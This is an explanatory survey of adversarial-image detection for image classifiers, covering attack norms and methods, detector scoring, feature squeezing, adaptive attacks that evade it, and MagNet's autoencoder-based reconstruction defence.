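# Detecting adversarial images by regenerating them: semantic-contradiction detectors, feature squeezing and input reconstruction

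## Adversarial examples, detectors and how they are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, while a person sees no change in what it shows. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such images for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found it odd that networks which generalise well to new photographs should fail on images that people can't tell from ordinary ones. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) altered the colour values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. This changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to "gibbon".

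Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a weighted sum, an operation that neural networks repeat in layer after layer. Suppose the sum has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker raises each input by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, the sum increases by εmn. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with n, and even an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has n = 3,072.

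One defense against adversarial images is adversarial training, which generates many of them and trains the classifier to label them correctly. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which accepts or rejects each input before anyone relies on the label. Several of the best-studied detectors make a simplified copy or a reconstruction of the image and compare it with the original.

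### Budgets and norms

The classifier gives image x the label C(x). In an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a nearby image x′ that gets any other label, so C(x′) ≠ C(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and needs C(x′) = t, which is harder. "Nearby" means that the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

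Researchers commonly use four distances, or norms, all calculated on pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives all four for two alterations of a 32-by-32 colour image. One changes every colour value by 8/255, a common limit in experiments, and the other turns a single black pixel white.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any value | 0.031 | 1 |
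| L2 | the Euclidean distance (root of the summed squares) | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | the sum of all changes, ignoring sign | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 | the number of pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |

The faint haze and the white speck are almost the same size under L2 but differ by a factor of 32 under L∞, so a claim of robustness needs to specify its norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) conceded in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the four measures matches human vision perfectly. Researchers still use them because they are exact. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence that fails against such bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

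Most of the test pictures come from four collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. GTSRB holds photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and ImageNet holds larger photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warned against testing on MNIST alone, because some of the detectors they studied made an attack on digits slightly easier to see, but none made a visible difference on CIFAR-10.

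### Six attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's training loss, which tells the attacker how to nudge each pixel so that the classifier does worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, repeats this with smaller steps and clips the result back inside the budget after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is in practice BIM from a random starting point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on single images. They found that the losses it reached hardly varied, and conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Carlini and colleagues see little use in running both BIM and PGD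 because they are so alike, which matters when a detector's results list them as two separate successes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of spending a fixed budget, it searches for the smallest change that produces the target label, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ falls as the target's raw score overtakes the scores of the other classes, and a binary search sets the constant c. (That is the L2 version; there are L∞ and L0 versions as well.) EAD, the elastic-net attack of Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adds a third term, β‖x′ − x‖₁, which favours changes to few pixels. With β = 0 it reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

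Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, another gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases it found lower robustness than originally reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

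### What the attacker knows

In their standard form, all six attacks target only the classifier. When a detector is added, the outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker accounts for it. In an unaware attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, but doesn't know there is a detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both and optimises against both. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), add the condition that the attacker builds the attack after the defenders have fixed every detail of the defence.

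Papers use different terms for an attacker who does not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) call this attacker "zero-knowledge", and *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) calls the resulting images "static". *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the detector ContraNet, calls the same attacker "white-box", so ContraNet's "white-box" scores are for attacks by someone unaware of it. Other researchers commonly use "white-box" for the opposite case. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the whole defence, including the detector. A survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), defines it as complete access to the target model, which leaves open whether the target includes the detector.

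One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017 shows how much the distinction matters. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks made without knowledge of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the network with the extra class, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

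Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the unaware attacker. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. An adaptive test is not strong evidence when a defence's own inventors run it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had attempted adaptive evaluations.

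### Scoring the detector

A detector typically computes a suspicion score for each input and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

false positive rate (FPR) = clean inputs rejected / all clean inputs

true positive rate (TPR) = adversarial inputs rejected / all adversarial inputs

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Researchers therefore fix the FPR first, often at 5%, and report the TPR at that setting. For example, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of clean-image scores, so that roughly one clean image in twenty is wrongly flagged as adversarial.

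Neither rate means much alone. A detector that rejected every input, for example, would have a TPR of 100%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a TPR of at least 98.8% on ImageNet, but the only upper bound it gives for the FPR is 55%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC averages over every threshold, including those no one would use, so it can overstate how useful a detector is. Under an adaptive PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far has an AUC of 79%, but its TPR is 39% at an FPR of 5% and 22% at an FPR of 1%. When the attacker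 switches from an L∞ to an L2 budget, the TPR at an FPR of 5% drops to under 3%.

A detector also costs something when nobody is attacking. Yang and colleagues measure this with a clean accuracy for classifier and detector together:

clean accuracy = (right label and accepted + wrong label and rejected) / all clean inputs

On CIFAR-10, the classifier is 95.5% accurate alone and 92.0% accurate with ContraNet. The accuracy formula counts rejecting an image the classifier would have got wrong as a success, so the share of clean images that are accepted and correctly labelled is somewhat lower than 92.0%.

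### Robust accuracy and weak attacks

Robust accuracy, for a classifier with a detector, is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker fails:

robust accuracy = 1 − (attacks that fool the classifier and pass the detector) / all attacks

An attacker can fail in two ways, since the classifier may keep the right label or the detector may reject the image. Let a be the share of attacks that fool the classifier, and measure the TPR on those attacks only. A fraction 1 − TPR of them slips past the detector, so the attacker wins on a share a(1 − TPR) of all inputs, and

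robust accuracy = 1 − a(1 − TPR)

If a is small, robust accuracy is high whatever the detector does. Yang and colleagues' results show this effect for feature squeezing, an early detector, tested on MNIST at an FPR of 5%. The last column gives the value of a calculated from the equation.

| Unaware attack | TPR | Robust accuracy | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 14.8% | 96.7% | 4% |
| BIM | 13.8% | 96.5% | 4% |
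| EAD | 5.1% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.7% | 17.5% | 100% |

Feature squeezing looks excellent against PGD and hopeless against EAD when scored by robust accuracy, but its TPR is poor against both. The difference in robust accuracy comes from the attacks. PGD and BIM were limited to changing each pixel by 8/255, about an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same digits, and they seem to have rarely changed the label. Yang and colleagues list the same L∞ limit for Carlini-Wagner, but that attack keeps searching until the label changes and may well have exceeded it.

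The equation can also be used to check published numbers. Since a cannot exceed 1, robust accuracy cannot be lower than the TPR. For ContraNet against PGD on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report a TPR of 92.6% and a robust accuracy of 90.6%, so the two figures cannot come from the same set of images. The gap is small, but it is a reason not to rely on differences of one or two points.

In newer work, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report attack success and detector evasion separately. Their attacks reached the target label at least 96.4% of the time. The bypass rate is the share of those successful attacks that the detector accepts, and it is 57% under adaptive PGD on CIFAR-10.

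### When attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic would. The one in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) is half clean and half adversarial. On such a set, a detector with a TPR of 92.6% and an FPR of 5% looks trustworthy, because about 95% of the images it rejects are adversarial.

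If the same detector screened a million images, of which 100 were attacks, it would catch about 93 of the attacks. It would also reject 5% of the 999,900 clean images, or about 50,000, so only about one rejection in 540 would be a real attack. For half of the rejections to be real attacks, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, less than one five-hundredth of the 5% at which researchers commonly report results.

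Whether 50,000 needless refusals matter depends on what happens after a refusal. Xu and colleagues imagine a drone that flies back to base when its detector raises an alarm, so a false alarm wastes a whole flight. More false alarms might be acceptable on a website that sends doubtful uploads to a human reviewer. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be too much when attacks are very unlikely and errors on them do little harm.

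### Three signals to threshold

Detectors that use a second version of the image differ mainly in what they compare. Feature squeezing removes detail from the image, for instance by rounding its colours, and runs the classifier again. Its score is how much the prediction changes, on the theory that removing detail does not change the label of a clean image but often changes that of an adversarial one.

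Other methods use a model trained on clean images to rebuild the input without reference to its label. One of the two detectors in MagNet, a 2017 defence, flags an input if its reconstruction error, the distance between the input and its rebuilt copy, exceeds a threshold. Many similar defences set no threshold and only classify the rebuilt image.

ContraNet regenerates the image from the input's low-level features, such as colour and texture, and the label the classifier gave it. Its score is the mismatch between the regenerated image and the input. If the classifier has called a panda a gibbon, the regenerated image should look something like a gibbon.

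## Feature squeezing

An image file records far more detail than people need to recognise what it shows. A colour pixel can take about 16 million values, yet people have little trouble recognising things in black-and-white photographs. Xu and colleagues argued that the extra detail gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial images. They call an operation that removes some of this detail a squeezer. It turns many slightly different images into the same image, so it should remove a perturbation that depends on the discarded detail.

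The detector runs the classifier several times on each input:

1. Classify the image x and keep all the class probabilities, g(x), instead of only the top label.
2. Make a squeezed copy with each squeezer and classify every copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of the original. This sum is the L1 distance between the two predictions.
4. Take the largest distance as the score, and reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

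In symbols, with x₁, x₂ and so on for the squeezed copies:

score(x) = max( ‖g(x) − g(x₁)‖₁, ‖g(x) − g(x₂)‖₁, … )

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier gives all the probability to one class before squeezing and to a different class after. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and an attacked photograph of a cat gets the probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) before squeezing and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) after. The score is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50. A clean photograph of a cat might go from (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.80, 0.12, 0.08), for a score of 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.20.

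Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceed it. This requires no adversarial examples, so the threshold isn't fitted to any particular attack. They take the maximum score across squeezers because the defender doesn't know which attack is coming and hopes that at least one squeezer will undo it. The drawback is that a clean image's score also comes from whichever squeezer changed the model's prediction most.

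Xu and colleagues don't recommend classifying only the squeezed copy of an image, because an attacker can exploit the squeezing. If a system reduces every image to pure black and white, an attacker can submit one in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but squeezing turns each pixel black or white, so the classifier receives whatever picture the attacker has drawn. Comparing the classifier's predictions for the original and squeezed images reveals the attack.

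### Three squeezers and what they remove

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to a smaller set of levels. To reduce a value v to i bits, Xu and colleagues compute

round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With 4 bits there are 16 levels, spaced 1/15 (about 0.067) apart. Multiplying a value of 0.37 by 15 gives 5.55, which rounds to 6 and becomes 0.40 when divided by 15. A value of 0.39 also becomes 0.40, but 0.36 gives 5.4, which rounds to 5 and becomes 0.33. Rounding therefore removes the difference between 0.37 and 0.39 but widens the smaller difference between 0.36 and 0.37 to a full level.

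Rounding can enlarge small changes in pixel values, which matters for colour photographs. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, raising them all by 8/255 pushes about 47% of them over a boundary between levels. After rounding, those values change by 0.067 and the rest don't change, so the average change is as large as it was before rounding. Rounding helps mainly by adding coarse errors, which can disrupt a perturbation that barely works.

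Rounding pixels to one bit works much better on handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With a cutoff of 0.5, it undoes any change of up to 0.30 to a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. It lowered the MNIST classifier's accuracy on clean images only from 99.43% to 99.33%, and raised its accuracy under the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 100%. Xu and colleagues also combined it with adversarial training. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in training, the adversarially trained classifier alone classified 14.8% of attacked digits correctly, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary classifier with one-bit rounding and 94.2% for the combination. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the rounding.

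Rounding does little against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot. A black pixel turned white is still white after rounding. Median smoothing handles this case by sliding a small window over the image and replacing each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a single white pixel is surrounded by black ones, every 2-by-2 window that includes it holds the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. The median is 0, so smoothing removes the white pixel. It would not remove a change that brightens all four pixels equally.

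Non-local means replaces each small patch of the image with a weighted average of similar patches from a wider area. Random noise tends to cancel out in the average, while edges stay fairly sharp. Xu and colleagues didn't use this method on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly after each treatment. The Carlini-Wagner attacks here target the next class in the list.

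| Squeezer | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 93.1 | 21 | 29 | 84 | 7 |
| 2-by-2 median | 89.3 | 38 | 56 | 87 | 88 |
| Non-local means | 91.2 | 27 | 46 | 84 | 11 |

Median smoothing repairs the most labels in every attack column, but it also costs the most accuracy on clean images.

### Detection rates against unaware attackers

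For each dataset, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly and attacked them in up to eleven ways. These included DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and JSMA, which alters a few influential pixels, as well as the attacks in the table. They used half of the resulting images to set the threshold and half to test it. Each attack's detection rate is therefore based on about 50 images, so one image changes it by about two percentage points.

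Their best combinations of squeezers performed as follows. The TPR counts only attacks that had fooled the classifier.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | TPR | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2-by-2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2-by-2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2-by-2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

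The false positive rate on ImageNet exceeded the 5% target, so the detector would have caught somewhat fewer attacks had it met that target. Xu and colleagues also chose these combinations because they performed best on the attacks tested, so the results slightly overstate the detector's performance.

The detection threshold is much higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST, squeezing barely affects clean images, so the detector can reject an input when its probabilities shift by a fraction of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, squeezing disturbs clean images so much that a class's probability can drop by 0.57, say from 0.95 to 0.38, without the detector rejecting the image. Harsher squeezers disturb clean images even more. One-bit rounding on CIFAR-10 needed a threshold of 1.9997 out of a maximum of 2, and it caught 1.3% of attacks when used alone.

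Most of the detection on colour images comes from the median filter. It caught 83.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10 by itself. The other two squeezers added less than one percentage point there and about four on ImageNet.

The detector also depends on a classifier whose predictions are stable. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, had tried the median filter alone with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was only 78.3% accurate. The filter caught 95.3% of the attacks but also rejected 20.3% of clean images. They attributed these false alarms to the classifier, whose predictions were unstable for many ordinary photographs.

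The combined detectors did worst against the two simplest attacks, FGSM and BIM. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 20.8% of successful FGSM images and 55.0% of successful BIM images, compared with at least 98% for every version of Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, it caught 43.4% for FGSM and 64.4% for BIM. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because FGSM and BIM make larger changes to images than the newer attacks do, while feature squeezing is suited to small changes.

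Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.37 and moved no value by more than about 0.008. The L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the next class made larger changes (0.45 and 0.012), and the detector caught 98% of its images. The attacks' goals may explain the detection rates better than the size of the changes does. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that works, so it tends to leave an image only just inside the wrong class, where a little smoothing can move it back out. BIM keeps increasing the classifier's loss for as long as its budget allows.

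### Attackers who know about the squeezers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it worked. They adapted the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack to run two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its median-smoothed version. The optimiser used the gradients of both to search for an image that would fool the classifier with and without smoothing.

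Rounding was harder to include, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value and so gives no gradient. He and colleagues left it out of the gradient calculation. They restarted the search several times from random perturbations and kept only images whose final score, with rounding included, was below 0.3076. (Xu and colleagues describe the attack a little differently, as adding the L1 score to the objective as a penalty.)

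He and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on every image they tried. The table shows the average L2 change the attack needed. They used one-bit rounding for MNIST and three-bit rounding for CIFAR-10, with a 2-by-2 median filter for both.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

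Median smoothing, the best squeezer against unaware attackers, gave almost no protection against this attacker. The combined detector made the attacker's job harder. On MNIST, an L2 change of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 black pixels white, which is probably noticeable on a 28-by-28 digit. On CIFAR-10, however, a change of 0.601 is equivalent to changing every colour value by less than 3/255. A lower detector score means a less suspicious image, and the attacked CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean images they came from.

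*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes another way to work around the missing gradient. The attack first runs PGD on the rounded image, in steps about as large as the gap between levels, and then continues on the original image. This also reduced the detection rate significantly.

Xu and colleagues responded by running He and colleagues' attack on their own MNIST classifier, with the much stricter threshold of 0.0029. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% for untargeted attacks, 44% when the target was the next class and 24% when it was the least likely class. They also objected that the attack could change pixels by any amount, often leaving a digit that looked odd or unreadable. When they clipped each pixel's change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded 1% of the time and the targeted attacks never succeeded.

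The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack was designed to keep the L2 distance small, which doesn't prevent large changes to individual pixels, so clipping its output to the 0.3 limit afterwards can easily ruin a perturbation that would have worked. A fair test would optimise within that limit from the start, as PGD does. Xu and colleagues also ran the attack only on MNIST, because they had no version of non-local means that would work with it. They had no comparable answer to the CIFAR-10 results, where the changes were far smaller.

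### Adding randomness

Xu and colleagues also proposed making the squeezer unpredictable. An attacker who doesn't know the cutoff between black and white can't be sure which pixels will flip. They drew the cutoff from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625, and ran the attack again without any limit on pixel changes. They then adapted the attack to optimise against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together.

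| MNIST attack | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The adapted attack recovered most of the lost effectiveness, though it needed larger changes to the images. When targeting the least likely class, it even did better against the random cutoff than the original attack had against the fixed one. This suggests that the original attack could have been stronger and that its 24% result understates the danger.

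*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) adds random noise to every pixel before squeezing, using a new secret key for each image. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. Its detector scales each pixel to a whole number and rounds it to the prime just below or just above, depending on a secret bit. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in the classifier's internal features.

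Kaul and colleagues report detection accuracy of 97% to 98% on most attacks that ignore the detector. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% against their own adaptive attacks, which were built with knowledge of the design but not the secret bits. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a secret key of this kind, but the adapted attack on the random cutoff suggests that an attacker may not need the key if one perturbation works for most of its likely values.

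### Turning up ordinary attacks

Attackers can beat feature squeezing by making standard attacks stronger. Sharma and Chen (2018) showed this in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, using the same classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues.

For Carlini-Wagner and EAD, they raised κ (kappa), the lead in raw score that the wrong class must reach before the attack stops increasing it. A larger lead makes the wrong label more likely to survive the loss of detail from squeezing. The classifier then gives the same wrong answer before and after squeezing, so the detection score stays low. For BIM, they raised the perturbation budget.

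These are their untargeted results on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and passes the detector.

| Attack | Success | Average L2 change | Average largest change to any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| BIM, budget 0.07 | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |

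Xu and colleagues had also used κ = 10, but only for targeted attacks. Sharma and Chen's targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks all failed at that setting, while about a third of the images from their untargeted attacks got past feature squeezing. At κ = 50, their targeted attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time.

The budget of 0.07 for BIM is about 18/255, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so this row alone doesn't show that the detector fails at ordinary budgets. The Carlini-Wagner rows are stronger evidence against the detector, at least when changes are measured by L2 distance. The attack with κ = 30 changes an image less than half as much as shifting every value by 8/255 would.

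On MNIST, the attacks had to distort the images much more. EAD with κ = 30 succeeded 95% of the time, but it changed some pixels by 0.96 on average, almost from black to white. BIM reached 100% only when it could change each pixel by up to 0.9, and Sharma and Chen concede that the distortion was obvious.

These results and the trouble with BIM suggest that feature squeezing measures how easily a label changes when the image loses detail. Attacks that make the smallest possible change to an image tend to produce labels that change easily, and the detector catches them. An attacker can make the label harder to change by altering the image a little more, without using the detector.

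### What survives

The strongest remaining claim is for MNIST, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel. None of these adaptive or strengthened attacks clearly broke the combined detector within that limit, but no published test optimised against the whole detector while staying within the limit. Even if the claim holds, much of the robustness comes from the near-black and near-white pixels of handwritten digits, so there is little reason to expect similar robustness on photographs.

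For colour images, feature squeezing may still work as a screen that needs little computation, against attackers who don't know it is there. Results from recent re-tests differ on how well it works. Kaul and colleagues used a 2-by-2 median filter on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that allowed 20% false positives on the training images. They report accuracy on clean and attacked images together of 86.0% for Carlini-Wagner, 82.7% for AutoAttack, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM. If half the images were clean and a fifth of those raised false alarms, the detector caught about 92% of Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 42% of FGSM attacks. Xu and colleagues found the same order of difficulty. For blurring, rotation and changes to an image's frequency content, accuracy was between 50% and 53%, hardly better than chance.

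Li and Shoukry (2025) report quite different results on the same dataset in *KoALA*. With a budget of 2/255, feature squeezing caught 100% of PGD attacks, 5% of FGSM attacks and 14% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. They give no false positive rate for feature squeezing, so the 100% is hard to interpret, and their measure may include attacks that never changed the label. Yang and colleagues also got much lower rates than the original paper when they re-ran feature squeezing on MNIST. A detection rate for feature squeezing means little without the classifier, attack settings and threshold used to obtain it.

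The effectiveness of squeezing may depend a lot on the classifier. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested squeezers on small networks of the kind used on phones and cameras. Against FGSM with a very small budget, four-bit rounding restored the right label for 52% of attacked images on ResNet50, a larger conventional network, but for 16% on MobileNetV2 and 0.2% on EfficientNetB0. The weak result on MobileNetV2 is consistent with that of Xu and colleagues, whose ImageNet classifier was also a MobileNet and for which the same rounding restored only 5% of FGSM images.

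Feature squeezing works as a detector when predictions stay about the same on clean images and change on adversarial ones. Mukta and colleagues suggest that small networks could still use squeezing to detect attacks because it disrupts predictions on clean images while rarely correcting those on attacked ones, but this reverses the requirement. On EfficientNetB0, four-bit rounding cut accuracy on clean images from 100% to 57%, so a threshold that left 95% of them unflagged would have to be very high. They report an anomaly in how that network scales its inputs, so its figures are somewhat uncertain. They did not measure detection rates at any threshold.

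Researchers have also begun to use feature squeezing as a baseline for models that answer questions about images. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) marks the model's answers before and after squeezing against the correct answer, and uses the change in credit as the score. That works for comparing attacks in a laboratory, but a deployed detector would not have the correct answer. It would need another way to tell whether two free-form answers differ in substance or only in wording.

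## Defences that rebuild the image with an autoencoder or GAN

Feature squeezing applies the same fixed operations to every image. A neural network trained on clean images can instead learn what they look like and rebuild each input to match. These defences rely on the manifold assumption. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and almost every combination of values looks like static. Real digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness, so they should lie on or near a surface with far fewer than 784 dimensions. Researchers call this surface a manifold and assume that an attacker's perturbation will almost always push an image off it.

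Meng and Chen (2017) based their defence, *MagNet*, on this assumption. They argue that classifiers mislabel adversarial images for two reasons. Some images lie so far from the manifold that no label fits, but the classifier must still assign one. Others lie close to the manifold, in places where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet uses detectors to reject images far from the manifold and a "reformer" to move the nearby ones towards it. Meng and Chen trained the detectors and reformer on clean images alone and left the classifier unchanged.

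### How MagNet works

The detectors and the reformer are autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input to their output. An encoder turns the image x into an internal code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image, ae(x). Training reduces the squared difference between the two. MagNet then handles each new image in three steps:

1. Measure the reconstruction error, E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖, with the L1 or L2 norm. Reject the image if the error exceeds a threshold.
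2. Classify both x and ae(x). Reject the image if the two sets of probabilities differ too much.
3. If the image passes, give the rebuilt copy ae(x) to the classifier and use that label.

The second step is meant to catch perturbations that are too small to cause a large reconstruction error but still affect the classifier. It compares the two predictions by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P holds the classifier's probabilities for x, Q holds those for ae(x), and M is the average of P and Q, then

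JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. This step resembles feature squeezing, with an autoencoder as the squeezer.

Meng and Chen ran into a numerical problem here. A classifier turns its raw scores l into probabilities with the softmax function, and when one score is far ahead, its probability is almost exactly 1. A large change in the scores may then barely change the probabilities. They therefore divided the scores by a temperature T greater than 1:

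Pᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

Suppose there are two classes, and rebuilding the image cuts the leading class's logit advantage from 20 to 10. At a temperature of T = 1, its probability is above 0.9999 before and after, so the detector measures almost no difference. At T = 10, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used one detector with a temperature of 10 and another with 40, because lower temperatures worked better on low-confidence attacks and higher ones on high-confidence attacks. On MNIST, they used only reconstruction error.

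They set each detector's threshold on clean images. Each MNIST detector could wrongly reject at most 0.1% of them. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5% for the reconstruction error detector and 1% for each divergence detector, all much stricter than the 5% common elsewhere. The whole defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Against attackers unaware of MagNet, robust accuracy on MNIST was above 99% for nine of ten attacks and 92.0% for the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. Some of these attacks, such as FGSM, were very weak. The FGSM attacks changed pixels by at most 0.01, a thirtieth of the usual MNIST limit, and even without MagNet, the classifier labelled at least 91% of those images correctly. On CIFAR-10, where the results are more informative, robust accuracy was 93.7% for the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, 83.0% for L∞ and 77.5%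 for L0.

### Why reconstruction error misses small changes

On CIFAR-10, when Meng and Chen doubled the L2 budget of an iterative attack from 0.25 to 0.50, robust accuracy rose from 76.3% to 83.3%. The larger changes fooled the classifier more often, but they were also easier for the detectors to catch.

A little arithmetic shows why small changes get through. Let δ be the perturbation, so that x′ = x + δ, and suppose the autoencoder ignores it completely and rebuilds x′ exactly as it would have rebuilt x. The perturbation then adds to the error that the clean image already had. If the two are unrelated, their squares add:

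E(x′)² ≈ E(x)² + ‖δ‖₂²

If the clean image's error is 1.0 and the perturbation has an L2 size of 0.3, which is typical of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, the error rises only to 1.04. Some photographs are much harder to rebuild than others, so a 4% increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The threshold must be higher than the errors of nearly all clean images, including the busiest ones.

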